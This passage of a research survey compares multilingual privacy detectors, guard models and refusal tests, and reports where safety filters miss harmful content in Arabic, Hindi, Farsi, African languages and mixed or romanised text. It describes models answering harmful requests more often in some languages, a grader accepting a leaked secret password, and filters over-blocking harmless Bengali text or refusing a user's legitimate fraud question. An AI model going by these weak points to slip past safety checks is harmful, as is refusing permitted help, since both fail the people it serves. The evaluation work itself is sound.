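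Of REDACT's 25 languages, Arabic is the only one widely spoken as a first language in Africa, and Hindi is the only one from South Asia. REDACT classes 16 of its languages as lower-resource, but at least seven of those must be European languages or regional varieties of them, because the list has only nine others. *Meddies-PII* (2026) covers some Asian languages that REDACT lacks, including Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Vietnamese, with 300 synthetic medical documents for each of its 17 languages, but it has no African languages. MasakhaNER covers 20 African languages but doesn't label phone numbers, addresses or ID numbers. There is therefore very little evidence on whether a filter would find a Nigerian's national ID number in a Yorùbá message. The closest test so far is OpenAI's own set of synthetic Hausa texts, where its Privacy Filter missed a fifth of the personal data.

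### One number through RECAP's three steps

Identifier formats vary by locale, which is a good reason to combine patterns with a language model. RECAP, a system by Rajgarhia and colleagues at the data company Centific, does this for 13 locales and more than 300 types of personal data. Each locale has its own patterns and instructions, so the Indian version looks for Aadhaar numbers (India's 12-digit national ID) and the Belgian version looks for social security numbers.

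Suppose a Hindi message contains an Aadhaar number that starts with 91, which is also India's telephone code.

1. The patterns mark the number twice, as an Aadhaar number and as a phone number with its country code. Meanwhile, GPT-4o reads the whole message and marks names, addresses, usernames and passwords, which have no fixed format.
2. GPT-4o receives the message again, with the position of the number and the two possible labels. If the nearby words mention an ID card, it should choose Aadhaar.
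3. The system cleans up what is left. If the message also includes the address "24 Lincoln Avenue, NY", the pattern for ages may have marked "24", and RECAP deletes that mark because it lies inside the address. For ages and card security codes elsewhere in the text, GPT-4o checks the surrounding sentences and removes implausible ones.

The second and third steps raised overall F1 from 0.511 to 0.657, mostly by removing false marks. Precision rose from 0.516 to 0.729, but recall rose only from 0.522 to 0.605, so the finished system still failed to mark about 40% of the items with the right boundaries.

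The table compares RECAP with an existing name detector for each language and with GPT-4o on its own, using exact boundaries.

| Language and country | Number of texts | Name detector, F1 | GPT-4o alone, F1 | RECAP, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, Belgium | 45 | 0.284 | 0.617 | 0.834 |
| Finnish, Finland | 150 | 0.330 | 0.653 | 0.730 |
| Swedish, Sweden | 150 | 0.689 | 0.512 | 0.703 |
| Hindi, India | 150+ | 0.209 | 0.641 | 0.696 |
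| Chinese, China | 105 | 0.302 | 0.654 | 0.680 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 45 | 0.244 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 150+ | 0.694 | 0.481 | 0.571 |
| Arabic, United Arab Emirates | 150 | 0.309 | 0.531 | 0.567 |
| All 13 locales (weighted) | – | 0.360 | 0.558 | 0.657 |

Rajgarhia and colleagues report overall gains of 82% (30 F1 points) over the name detectors and 17% (10 points) over GPT-4o alone. The gain over GPT-4o was largest in Portugal, Belgium and Sweden, at 19 to 23 points, and much smaller for Hindi (5.5), Arabic (3.6) and Chinese in China (2.6). The combination therefore helped least in some of the languages that have no capital letters to help detectors find names.

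The researchers count even Sweden, the Netherlands and China as "low-resource" locales. The test texts are synthetic, and Centific produced both the system and the benchmark. The results may also contain an error, because the name detector has identical numbers of hits and misses for Brazil and Portugal, although the two sets have different numbers of texts.

The comparison between RECAP and the name detectors is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the detectors look for only a few types of names while RECAP looks for hundreds of types of data. In Vietnamese, the name detector had a recall of 0.82 on its few types, and RECAP had a recall of 0.45 on its much longer list. A Vietnamese company that needs to mask only names might do better with the name detector.

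## Guard models that screen chatbot messages in many languages

A guard model has to judge whether a whole message is harmful, so it needs to understand the language fairly well, whereas a name detector can often rely on a capital letter or a list of names. If the guard model misses a harmful request, the assistant may still refuse it.

### How a guard model learns what to flag

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from text in many languages. They give it thousands of messages and answers labelled safe or unsafe, and adjust it until its predictions match the labels. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, explain how their guard turns a prediction into a decision. It computes one score (z) for "safe" and one for "unsafe" as the first word of its output, then converts them into a probability:

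p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The guard flags the text if this probability reaches the threshold, for example 0.5. If the "unsafe" score for an English threat is 2 points above the "safe" score, the probability is 0.88 and the guard flags the threat. If the "unsafe" score for the same threat in Arabic is half a point below the "safe" score, the probability is 0.38 and the guard misses it. A threshold of 0.3 would catch it, but lowering the threshold usually also causes more false alarms.

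Most labelled safety data is in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a multilingual guard, argues that a guard can work well in English and poorly in other languages, even if its base model understands them, because it was never trained on where the boundary between safe and unsafe messages lies in those languages.

Two guards from the chipmaker NVIDIA support this explanation. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested an older guard trained on English safety data. Its F1 on toxic prompts was 0.973 in English and 0.245 in Arabic. They then trained the same base model on safety data they had translated into eight more languages, and the new guard scored 0.970 in English and 0.859 in Arabic. The base model must already have been able to process Arabic well enough, so the older guard's weakness came from a lack of safety examples in languages other than English.

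### The RTP-LX comparison

Those prompts come from RTP-LX, a set of over 1,000 human-translated toxic prompts per language. Wang and Li used it to compare their guard model with others. The table shows some of the F1 scores.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Spanish | Arabic | Average, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.939 | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.173 | 0.439 |
| PolyGuard | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.849 | 0.809 |
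| Llama Guard 3 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.850 |
| OpenGuardrails | 0.905 | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.973 |

WildGuard's training data is all in English. It still works fairly well in Chinese and Spanish, but almost not at all in Arabic.

The low F1 scores here must come mostly from misses rather than false alarms, because RTP-LX consists mainly of toxic prompts. If every prompt were toxic, precision would be 1 and recall would be F1 / (2 − F1). Recall would then be 89% in English and 9% in Arabic for WildGuard, 84% and 74% for PolyGuard, and 33% and 30% for Llama Guard 3.

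Of these three, Llama Guard 3 treats the two languages most equally, but PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers much better. Llama Guard 3 does better on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, with an F1 of 0.799 in English and 0.770 in Arabic. Meta's policy for the model probably doesn't cover much of the insulting language in RTP-LX.

RTP-LX contains so little harmless text that it measures almost nothing about false alarms, and a guard that flagged every message would score close to 1. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators measured false alarms separately. Llama Guard had almost none, while Google's small model Gemma 2B wrongly flagged up to 40% of harmless text. A guard may therefore score low on RTP-LX partly because it flags messages sparingly.

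Wang and Li were promoting their own system, and their company sells training services for it, but their figures for rival guards look sound. In NVIDIA's tests on the same dataset, PolyGuard scored 0.916 in English and 0.828 in Arabic, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.495 in English and 0.442 in Arabic.

The figures for OpenGuardrails itself are harder to believe. It scores higher in Arabic than in English, and the paper doesn't explain why. On PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, Wang and Li report an average F1 of 0.972 for screening answers, compared with 0.781 for the best rival. More than a year later, a new guard developed partly by studying its own failures on that benchmark reached only 0.831. Someone outside the company should repeat the test before a buyer relies on the result.

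### Translated and culturally adapted training data

PolyGuard's developers collected 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. Mustafa and Wu report that 77% are machine translations of English data, and the rest include real conversations between people and chatbots. Training on these examples gave PolyGuard a good Arabic score, which WildGuard lacks.

Translation alone can produce odd examples, such as a joke about an American minority that nobody in India would tell. Joshi and colleagues therefore adapted NVIDIA's English data before translating it:

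1. A language model separates generic examples, such as a question about how to rob a house, from those tied to a particular culture.
2. A second model rewrites the culture-specific examples in English for each target culture, changing names, festivals, food and so on. Four models then vote on whether each new text is safe, and the researchers keep it only if the majority agrees with the original label.
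3. Google Translate translates everything. The researchers chose it partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text, as language models sometimes do.
4. A program translates each text back into English, and an English guard labels both versions. The researchers discard the text if the labels differ, or if a language model rates the translation as poor.

The resulting dataset had 386,661 examples in nine languages. Most of the improvement came from plain translation, which raised the average F1 on six test sets from 0.642 to 0.817. Cultural adaptation raised it to 0.828. Synthetic examples of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and stricter filtering raised it to 0.842.

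The gain from cultural adaptation is small, and on RTP-LX the score fell slightly. This may be because the adaptation was shallow. GPT-4o rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some texts came back unchanged. The adaptation also kept the original list of harm types, and rewriting American examples can't teach a guard about harms missing from the American data. Mustafa and Wu cite an Indonesian benchmark with seven local types of harm that the usual lists leave out, including the misuse of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy.

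Each guard did better on its own developers' test. PolyGuard scored 0.847 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, against 0.793 for NVIDIA's guard. On the answers in NVIDIA's test set, NVIDIA's guard scored 0.855 and PolyGuard 0.804. A buyer who saw only one of these results could choose the wrong guard for their purpose.

The NVIDIA results also show a large remaining gap between English and Arabic on the XSafety test set, though part of it probably comes from the labels. The final guard caught 81% of the prompts labelled harmful in English and 50% in Arabic. The published F1 and recall imply a precision of 72% in English and exactly 100% in Arabic, most likely because the English version included prompts labelled safe while the Arabic version counted every prompt as harmful. On another set of harmful prompts, Aya Red-teaming, the same guard caught 90% in English and 94% in Arabic.

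### IndicGuard's one-point gap

India has many widely spoken languages that NVIDIA's data doesn't cover. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard in English and ten languages of the region, including Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. They report almost no gap between English and the other languages. On users' messages, F1 is 0.891 in English and averages 0.879 in the other ten. On assistants' answers, the difference is 0.010.

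The test data closely resemble the training data because the researchers took both from the NVIDIA collection and translated both with Google Translate. They translated the generic and jailbreak examples from English and the culture-specific ones from Hindi, keeping the original labels. For each language, they used 25,007 examples for training and 1,964 for testing.

The small gap shows that a guard small enough to train on two modest graphics cards can learn to recognize translated harmful text about equally well in eleven languages. The result may not hold for messages that Tamil speakers write themselves, which contain spellings, slang and insults that Google Translate wouldn't produce.

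The gap also widens outside the training languages. On users' messages in six languages left out of training, F1 ranged from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali, 5 to 14 points below English.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard never flagged a harmless prompt on XSTest, an English set of prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. This result appears to rest on a single prompt. The guard was right on 100% of the safe prompts, 58.57% of the unsafe ones and 58.67% overall. The overall figure can be this close to the unsafe figure only if almost no prompts counted as safe. With XSTest's 450 prompts, the percentages fit exactly one safe prompt and 449 unsafe ones.

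XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. IndicGuard flagged 263 of the 450 (58.44%), so at least 63 of the prompts it flagged were harmless, a false-alarm rate of at least 25%. The researchers probably made a labelling error when scoring the test.

### Thirteen languages to cover a hundred

Translating safety data into every language is expensive, and translation quality is poor in many of them. *CultureGuard* found that training a guard model on a few languages can be enough. A model trained in English and Hindi had an average F1 of 0.791 on prompts in 17 languages. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 0.843, but adding eight more languages raised it by only about 0.01.

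In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) chose the training languages systematically. They translated MultiJail's harmful requests into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each language and used a clustering program to sort the languages into eight groups based on these averages. They then picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, 13 in total, and trained the guard on translations of about 30,000 English examples.

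The larger version of the guard averaged an F1 of 0.863 on six English tests. On machine translations of the same tests into 11 languages it hadn't been trained on, its scores ranged from 0.826 in Icelandic to 0.863 in Javanese, with Hausa at 0.839.

Some of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false alarms. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half of the requests in its published set are harmless. A guard that flagged every request would score 0.667. CREST scored 0.781 in English but only 0.686 in Thai, so in Thai it did barely better than flagging everything.

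The choice of training language mattered less for guard models than for name detectors in African languages. In the group of Indian languages, a guard trained on Hindi scored 0.863 and one trained on Chinese scored 0.827. In the East and Southeast Asian group, the guard trained on Chinese scored higher than the one trained on Hindi by less than a point. This is probably because a bomb threat means the same thing in every language, whereas a name detector relies more on spelling and capital letters.

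CREST does worse on text that researchers collected directly from a culture. On one such dataset, Cultural Kaleidoscope, the larger version of CREST scored 0.568 and the smaller 0.694, while PolyGuard scored 0.757. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this weakness and say that machine translation limits both their training data and their tests.

### Local comments from Singapore

Many Singaporeans write Singlish, which mixes English with words from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. Singapore's government technology agency built a filter for Singlish and uses it in its own systems. The filter uses an OpenAI model to convert each text into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier uses these numbers to label the text as harmful or not (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LIONGUARD 2*). The classifier takes less than two minutes to retrain.

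Its training data has only 26,207 texts, 78% of them comments from Singaporean forums. Of six candidate language models, the three that agreed best with human annotators labelled the comments.

The table shows F1 on RabakBench, a benchmark of Singaporean text from the same research team.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.881 | 0.666 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.696 | not supported |
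| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.660 | 0.487 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.640 | 0.074 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.625 | 0.734 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.606 | 0.730 |

Local training data accounted for most of the difference. The same classifier averaged 0.803 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 0.453 when trained only on public English data, and 0.815 when trained on both. The same team created the filter and the benchmark, which gives LionGuard 2 some advantage, but it also had the highest Singlish scores on two other Singaporean test sets.

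When Tan and colleagues added comments that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Malay and Tamil to the training data, F1 on the Tamil part of RabakBench fell to 0.231, from 0.509 with Singlish training alone. They suspect that GPT-4o-mini toned down or misunderstood the comments, so texts labelled harmful were no longer harmful.

This seems to contradict the NVIDIA results, where translated data helped greatly. The source texts and the translator probably explain much of the difference. Slang-filled Singlish insults are harder to translate than typical English requests, and NVIDIA discarded translations whose safety label changed. The tests also differ, since many of NVIDIA's contain translated text, which a guard trained on translations is well prepared for.

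### Translating messages before screening them

A company could also translate each incoming message into English and give it to a good English guard. This requires no new training data, but it adds delay and cost. If the company uses an outside translation service, another firm also sees the user's message.

If all of RTP-LX's prompts are toxic, as assumed earlier, WildGuard's recall is 88.5% in English and PolyGuard's is 73.8% in Arabic. If WildGuard also misses every message that loses its toxicity in translation, then translating Arabic messages into English for WildGuard catches more than using PolyGuard directly when more than roughly 83% of toxic messages stay toxic (0.738 / 0.885). Even a mediocre translator would greatly improve on WildGuard's 9% recall on untranslated Arabic.

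Bansal and Mishra's results allow a nearly direct comparison between screening texts in their original languages and translating them into English first. On IndicSafe, a set of culturally specific texts from India, CREST scored 0.818 in the Indian languages and 0.849 on English translations. WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 0.881 on the translations, so translating these texts and using an English guard worked better than screening the originals with CREST. The scores don't show how many harmless texts each guard flagged.

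Translation can hide harmful content from the guard, for example by softening a threat. Mustafa and Wu describe a project in which ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. In another project, 71% of machine translations into Bengali contained errors, though a language model and human editors reduced this to 12%. Those translations were from English, and translating into English may be easier. A company that wants to screen translated messages should check how many harmful ones in each language still look harmful after translation.

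### When the safety policy is in Farsi

Some guards check chatbot answers against a written policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, tested three such guards on advice for asylum seekers. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in English and translated them into Farsi, making 60 prompts. In one scenario, an Iranian family wants to send money abroad despite sanctions. Three chatbots answered all the prompts, and each guard checked every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

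A guard model's judgment of an answer shouldn't depend on the language its policy is written in. But when the policy's language changed, a guard called Glider changed its score for the same answer by at least two points on a five-point scale in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. FlowJudge's scores changed that much in at most 3% of cases. GPT-5-nano's pass-or-fail verdicts changed in 10% to 21% of cases.

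FlowJudge's consistency is only weakly reassuring, because it gave nearly everything a high score. A Farsi-speaking researcher gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5, while FlowJudge gave them about 4.7. That gap of about 1.2 points compares with 0.4 for the English answers. FlowJudge was more lenient than the researcher with all three chatbots, and the gap was always at least slightly larger in Farsi than in English. A lenient guard could approve advice telling a refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled.

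Glider was stricter than the researcher in both languages. In five of six comparisons, its scores were closer to hers when the policy was in English. It also invented content more often with the Farsi policy. In one case it criticized an answer for terms that the answer didn't contain. A company that serves Farsi speakers might therefore do better to keep the policy in English.

The experiment is small, and only one person, a member of the team, rated the answers. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so some of their changes may be random. The researchers ran GPT-5-nano three times for this reason.

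### Dialect, romanised text and mixed languages

People don't always write to chatbots in the standard form of one language. Bengali speakers often type Bengali in Latin letters, or switch between Bengali and English within a sentence. A guard trained on machine translations has probably seen little such text, because translation programs normally produce standard Bengali in its own script. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a project on safety in Bengali, notes that PolyGuard and CultureGuard don't directly study romanised Bengali, mixed Bengali and English, or regional varieties. Their published scores therefore don't show how often the two guards would miss a threat written in these forms.

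Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and scored each one from 0 to 2 on each of nine features. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 scored 0 on dialect and mixed language. Only three scored 2, and two of those were built for Singapore.

The review also found heavy reliance on English sources. Only eight of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of text from native speakers. Two are entirely translated from English, two are synthetic, and the other 25 combine methods. MultiJail, for example, consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. AraSafe's creators instead collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, although about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

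These scores involve some judgment. When the second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, her scores matched the first author's only 51% of the time, and agreement was especially low on native text and dialect. The authors then clarified their definitions and revised the scores. The exact counts could still change, but better scoring is unlikely to turn 18 zeros into good coverage.

Some guards still work well on text that mixes languages. On a set of harmful requests that switch between languages, the smaller version of CREST scored 0.932 and PolyGuard 0.906, compared with 0.769 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.531 for DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard. Spelling and capitalization also affect some guards more than others. When Tan and colleagues added random typing errors and changes of capitals to Singlish texts, LionGuard 2's F1 fell by only 1.5 points, but OpenAI Moderation's fell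 from 0.640 to 0.522.

False alarms can be much worse than misses. Some filters flag text that a language model rates as unusual, on the theory that attacks often look strange. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which these filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed languages. A filter like this would make a chatbot almost useless to people who write in Bengali or mix languages. Yet only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure false alarms systematically.

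### Guard models in late 2026

Newer guards have improved, but not on every task. *PGuard* (2026), a November comparison, found that PolyGuard, released in 2025, still had the highest F1 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts (0.869), while the newer YuFeng-XGuard had the highest F1 on the answers (0.793).

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), also from November, reports a score of 0.831 on the same answers for a model about a tenth the size of YuFeng-XGuard. Across the 17 languages, the model missed 360 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones. Since 16.6% of the 29,053 answers are harmful, it missed about 7% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones.

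The score probably overstates how well the guard would perform on other messages. The guard's developers looked at where an earlier version failed on PolyGuardPrompts and generated extra training examples from those failures. The training data contains none of the benchmark's own texts, but it targets the kinds of prompts the earlier version got wrong. The extra examples raised F1 by 18 points, but the gain on a company's own users' messages would probably be smaller.

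Even with this help, guard models work better in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a miss rate of 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi, although the training data included Hindi.

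## Refusals of harmful requests, tested language by language

Assistants, like guard models, get most of their safety training in English, and researchers disagree about how well it teaches them to refuse harmful requests in other languages. Several studies found more harmful answers in low-resource languages. But in a large 2026 study, more than a third of the model configurations gave harmful answers most often in English.

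### A joint test by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes had finished testing by early 2025 and published the full results in January 2026. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. The institutes labelled them Model A and Model B in the results and didn't reveal which is which.

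The English test set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and the rest covered violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts in total, though some languages got only part of the set. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and an answer could pass without being a refusal.

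On average, people rated 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's as acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on prompts meant to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. In Swahili, the two models' acceptance rates differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm.

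On privacy, English did worse than some other languages. Its acceptance rate was about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. With 148 prompts per language and acceptance rates near 80%, a difference between two languages has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, so chance could explain the smaller gap. The larger gap is less likely to be due to chance, although comparing English with the best of several languages makes any gap look bigger. The English answers often contained a warning followed by the requested help. One answer began with a warning that finding a person's home address without consent could be illegal, then gave an outline of how to do it.

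Canada's institute compared both models' Farsi and English answers to 248 prompts, which made 496 pairs. In 21 pairs, only the Farsi answer was unacceptable, and in six, both were. The institute doesn't report how often only the English answer was unacceptable, so it's unclear from these counts which language did better overall. Most of the 21 Farsi answers were broadly safe but included an unsafe detail. When the user asked about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and reporting the matter, while the Farsi answer included advice to talk to the neighbour directly.

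The models were as likely to fail a prompt only in English as only in Cantonese. But they rarely answered Cantonese prompts in Cantonese. One model answered half of these prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin, so the result is weak evidence of how safe a Cantonese answer would be.

### Automatic graders are less reliable in some languages

The institutes also had a third language model grade the answers, to see whether it could replace human graders. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, it disagreed on 5% or less. The amount of digital text in a language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili.

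In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. These mistakes make a model look safer than it is, especially in languages where the grader makes many of them. Suppose people accept 70% of the answers in both Japanese and Swahili, and every disagreement is of this kind. With disagreement rates of 18.9% for Japanese and 5% for Swahili, the grader's acceptance rates would be 88.9% and 75%, a gap of about 14 points even though the model is equally safe in both languages.

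The grader also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. The models often gave reasons before refusing, or offered a legal alternative without explicitly refusing. Vij and colleagues found similar indirectness in French, Japanese and Korean, which they attribute to politeness. Automated counts of refusals would probably be too low in these languages.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a refusal rather than about safety. In French, people and the grader agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but on two of the three datasets they disagreed in 8% of cases on whether it was a refusal. Still, the grader made some serious errors, such as accepting a French answer that revealed a password the model was instructed to keep secret.

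Human grading is uneven too. Most languages had few graders, and Farsi had only one. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, their content differed more than 80% of the time, but the remaining mismatches could come from the graders.

### A formula for the chance of a safe answer

A model might fail more often in Swahili because it is worse at refusing in Swahili, because Swahili is hard for all models, or because a translator changed the meaning of some prompts. A simple failure rate doesn't separate these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study from May 2026. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the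 questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

The chance of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty, and more when ability is higher.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general ability to answer safely | Model |
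| δ | The change in that ability in a particular language | Model and language |
| β | The difficulty of the prompt in English | Prompt |
| γ | The extra difficulty of the language for all models | Language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond γ | Prompt and language |
| α | Discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

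In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In an invented example, a model has an ability of 0.92, the average in the study, and a prompt has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −2, which makes it fairly easy to handle safely. In English, ability minus difficulty is 0.92 − (−2) = 2.92, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2.92), or 95%. In another language, the model's ability is 0.3 lower, the language adds 0.4 to the difficulty and the prompt adds another 0.5. Ability minus difficulty is then (0.92 − 0.3) − (−2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 1.72, so the chance of a safe answer falls to σ(1.72), or 85%, and the chance of a harmful one rises from 5% to 15%.

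If τ is large, someone should check the translation of that prompt, but if δ is strongly negative, the model probably needs more safety training in that language.

It is hard to tell from the data alone whether a language is difficult in general (γ) or many prompts happen to be difficult in it (τ). The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. They tested this method on simulated data, where they knew the true values. In the hardest realistic case, half of all prompts had a language gap, and 27% of the 40 chosen prompts had one, compared with about 50% for a random choice. But when every gap made the prompt harder instead of easier, 60% of the chosen prompts had a gap. The split between γ and τ is therefore less certain than the failure rates.

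On a held-out fifth of the data, the formula gave a safe answer a higher probability than an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with about 90% for the best simpler method. It still did so 87.5% of the time for languages that weren't in the data used to fit it. For a new family of models, however, its predictions were slightly worse than a simple average of other models' results on the same prompt in the same language.

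### Models that fail most often in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of them at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. The prompts were the harmful requests from MultiJail, in all ten of its languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, giving 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded.

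Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

If all ten languages were equally safe, English would be the least safe for about six of the 61 by chance. But the same model behaves similarly at different settings, so the 22 results aren't independent. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models, compared with the one or two expected by chance. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its pattern probably reflects small differences, while Grok's differences are large.

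The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it didn't understand them. They had another model look for answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the prompt's language, such as a request for a translation. These made up 2.2% of Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after removing them, along with requests that the system blocked.

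| Language | Harmful answers from Grok | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction barely changes the results. It might miss vague answers from a model that only partly understood the prompt, since these count as genuine answers. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

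Grading errors are another possible explanation. Two of the researchers checked 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts, only 30 per language. One agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%. Their average agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 in English but 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. It was perfect in Swahili, but they read the Swahili answers through Google Translate. To create Grok's whole gap between English and Bengali, GPT-5.2 would have had to miss about 44% of the harmful Bengali answers while catching all the English ones. Errors that large seem unlikely given the overall agreement.

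The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of prompts, with one answer per prompt. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern, and eight GPT ones now did. So the English reversal appears on both MultiJail and XSafety, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the pattern. They suggest that some developers may have aimed for a different balance between helpfulness and safety. Another possible explanation is that MultiJail's prompts were written in English and may work better in English than in translation. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the pattern also appeared on XSafety, which uses machine translations instead of human ones. The XSafety result makes a problem with MultiJail's translators less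 likely, but harmful requests could become less effective in either kind of translation.

The models were also more likely in low-resource languages to answer the same prompt safely on one try and unsafely on another. A test that runs each prompt only once, like the government institutes' test, is therefore less precise in these languages, where precise results are most needed.

### Bad translations and harmless prompts

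Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 of MultiJail's translations and found noticeable problems in 11%. In the Bengali translation, for example, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm it up. Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations cause some of the most extreme values.

The car question accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, and it distorts Zhang and colleagues' broader finding that language gaps are largest for physical crimes such as theft. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 in the theft category average 4.0. Without the seven from the car question, the other 11 average about 2.1, which is lower than the average for hate speech. Weapons still rank fairly high, so the finding may be partly right, but the evidence on theft comes mostly from a single prompt.

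The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English prompts look, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a request for help stopping criminals from using the writer's credit card. A refusal to answer it counts as a safe response, although the user needed help.

### Refusal signals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues concluded in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) that safety training in English hardly carries over to four African languages. They tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen, four small models that anyone can download. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each to fit the local culture.

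Instead of grading the answers, the researchers mainly looked at what happens inside the model before it answers:

1. They gave the model harmful and harmless English prompts and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt.
2. They subtracted the average state for harmless prompts from the average state for harmful ones. The result, r, is the "refusal direction" in English.
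3. They did the same in each African language to get a second direction, s.
4. They calculated how much of the English direction is present in s, using the formula (r · s) / (r · r) × 100.

For example, if r is (4, 0) and s is (1, 3), then r · s is 4 and r · r is 16, so the African language retains 25% of the English signal. A negative result means harmful prompts in the African language move the model's state in the opposite direction from harmful prompts in English.

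The table shows the percentage retained for the direct translations in three of the models.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retains more than 10%. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references aren't the main problem.

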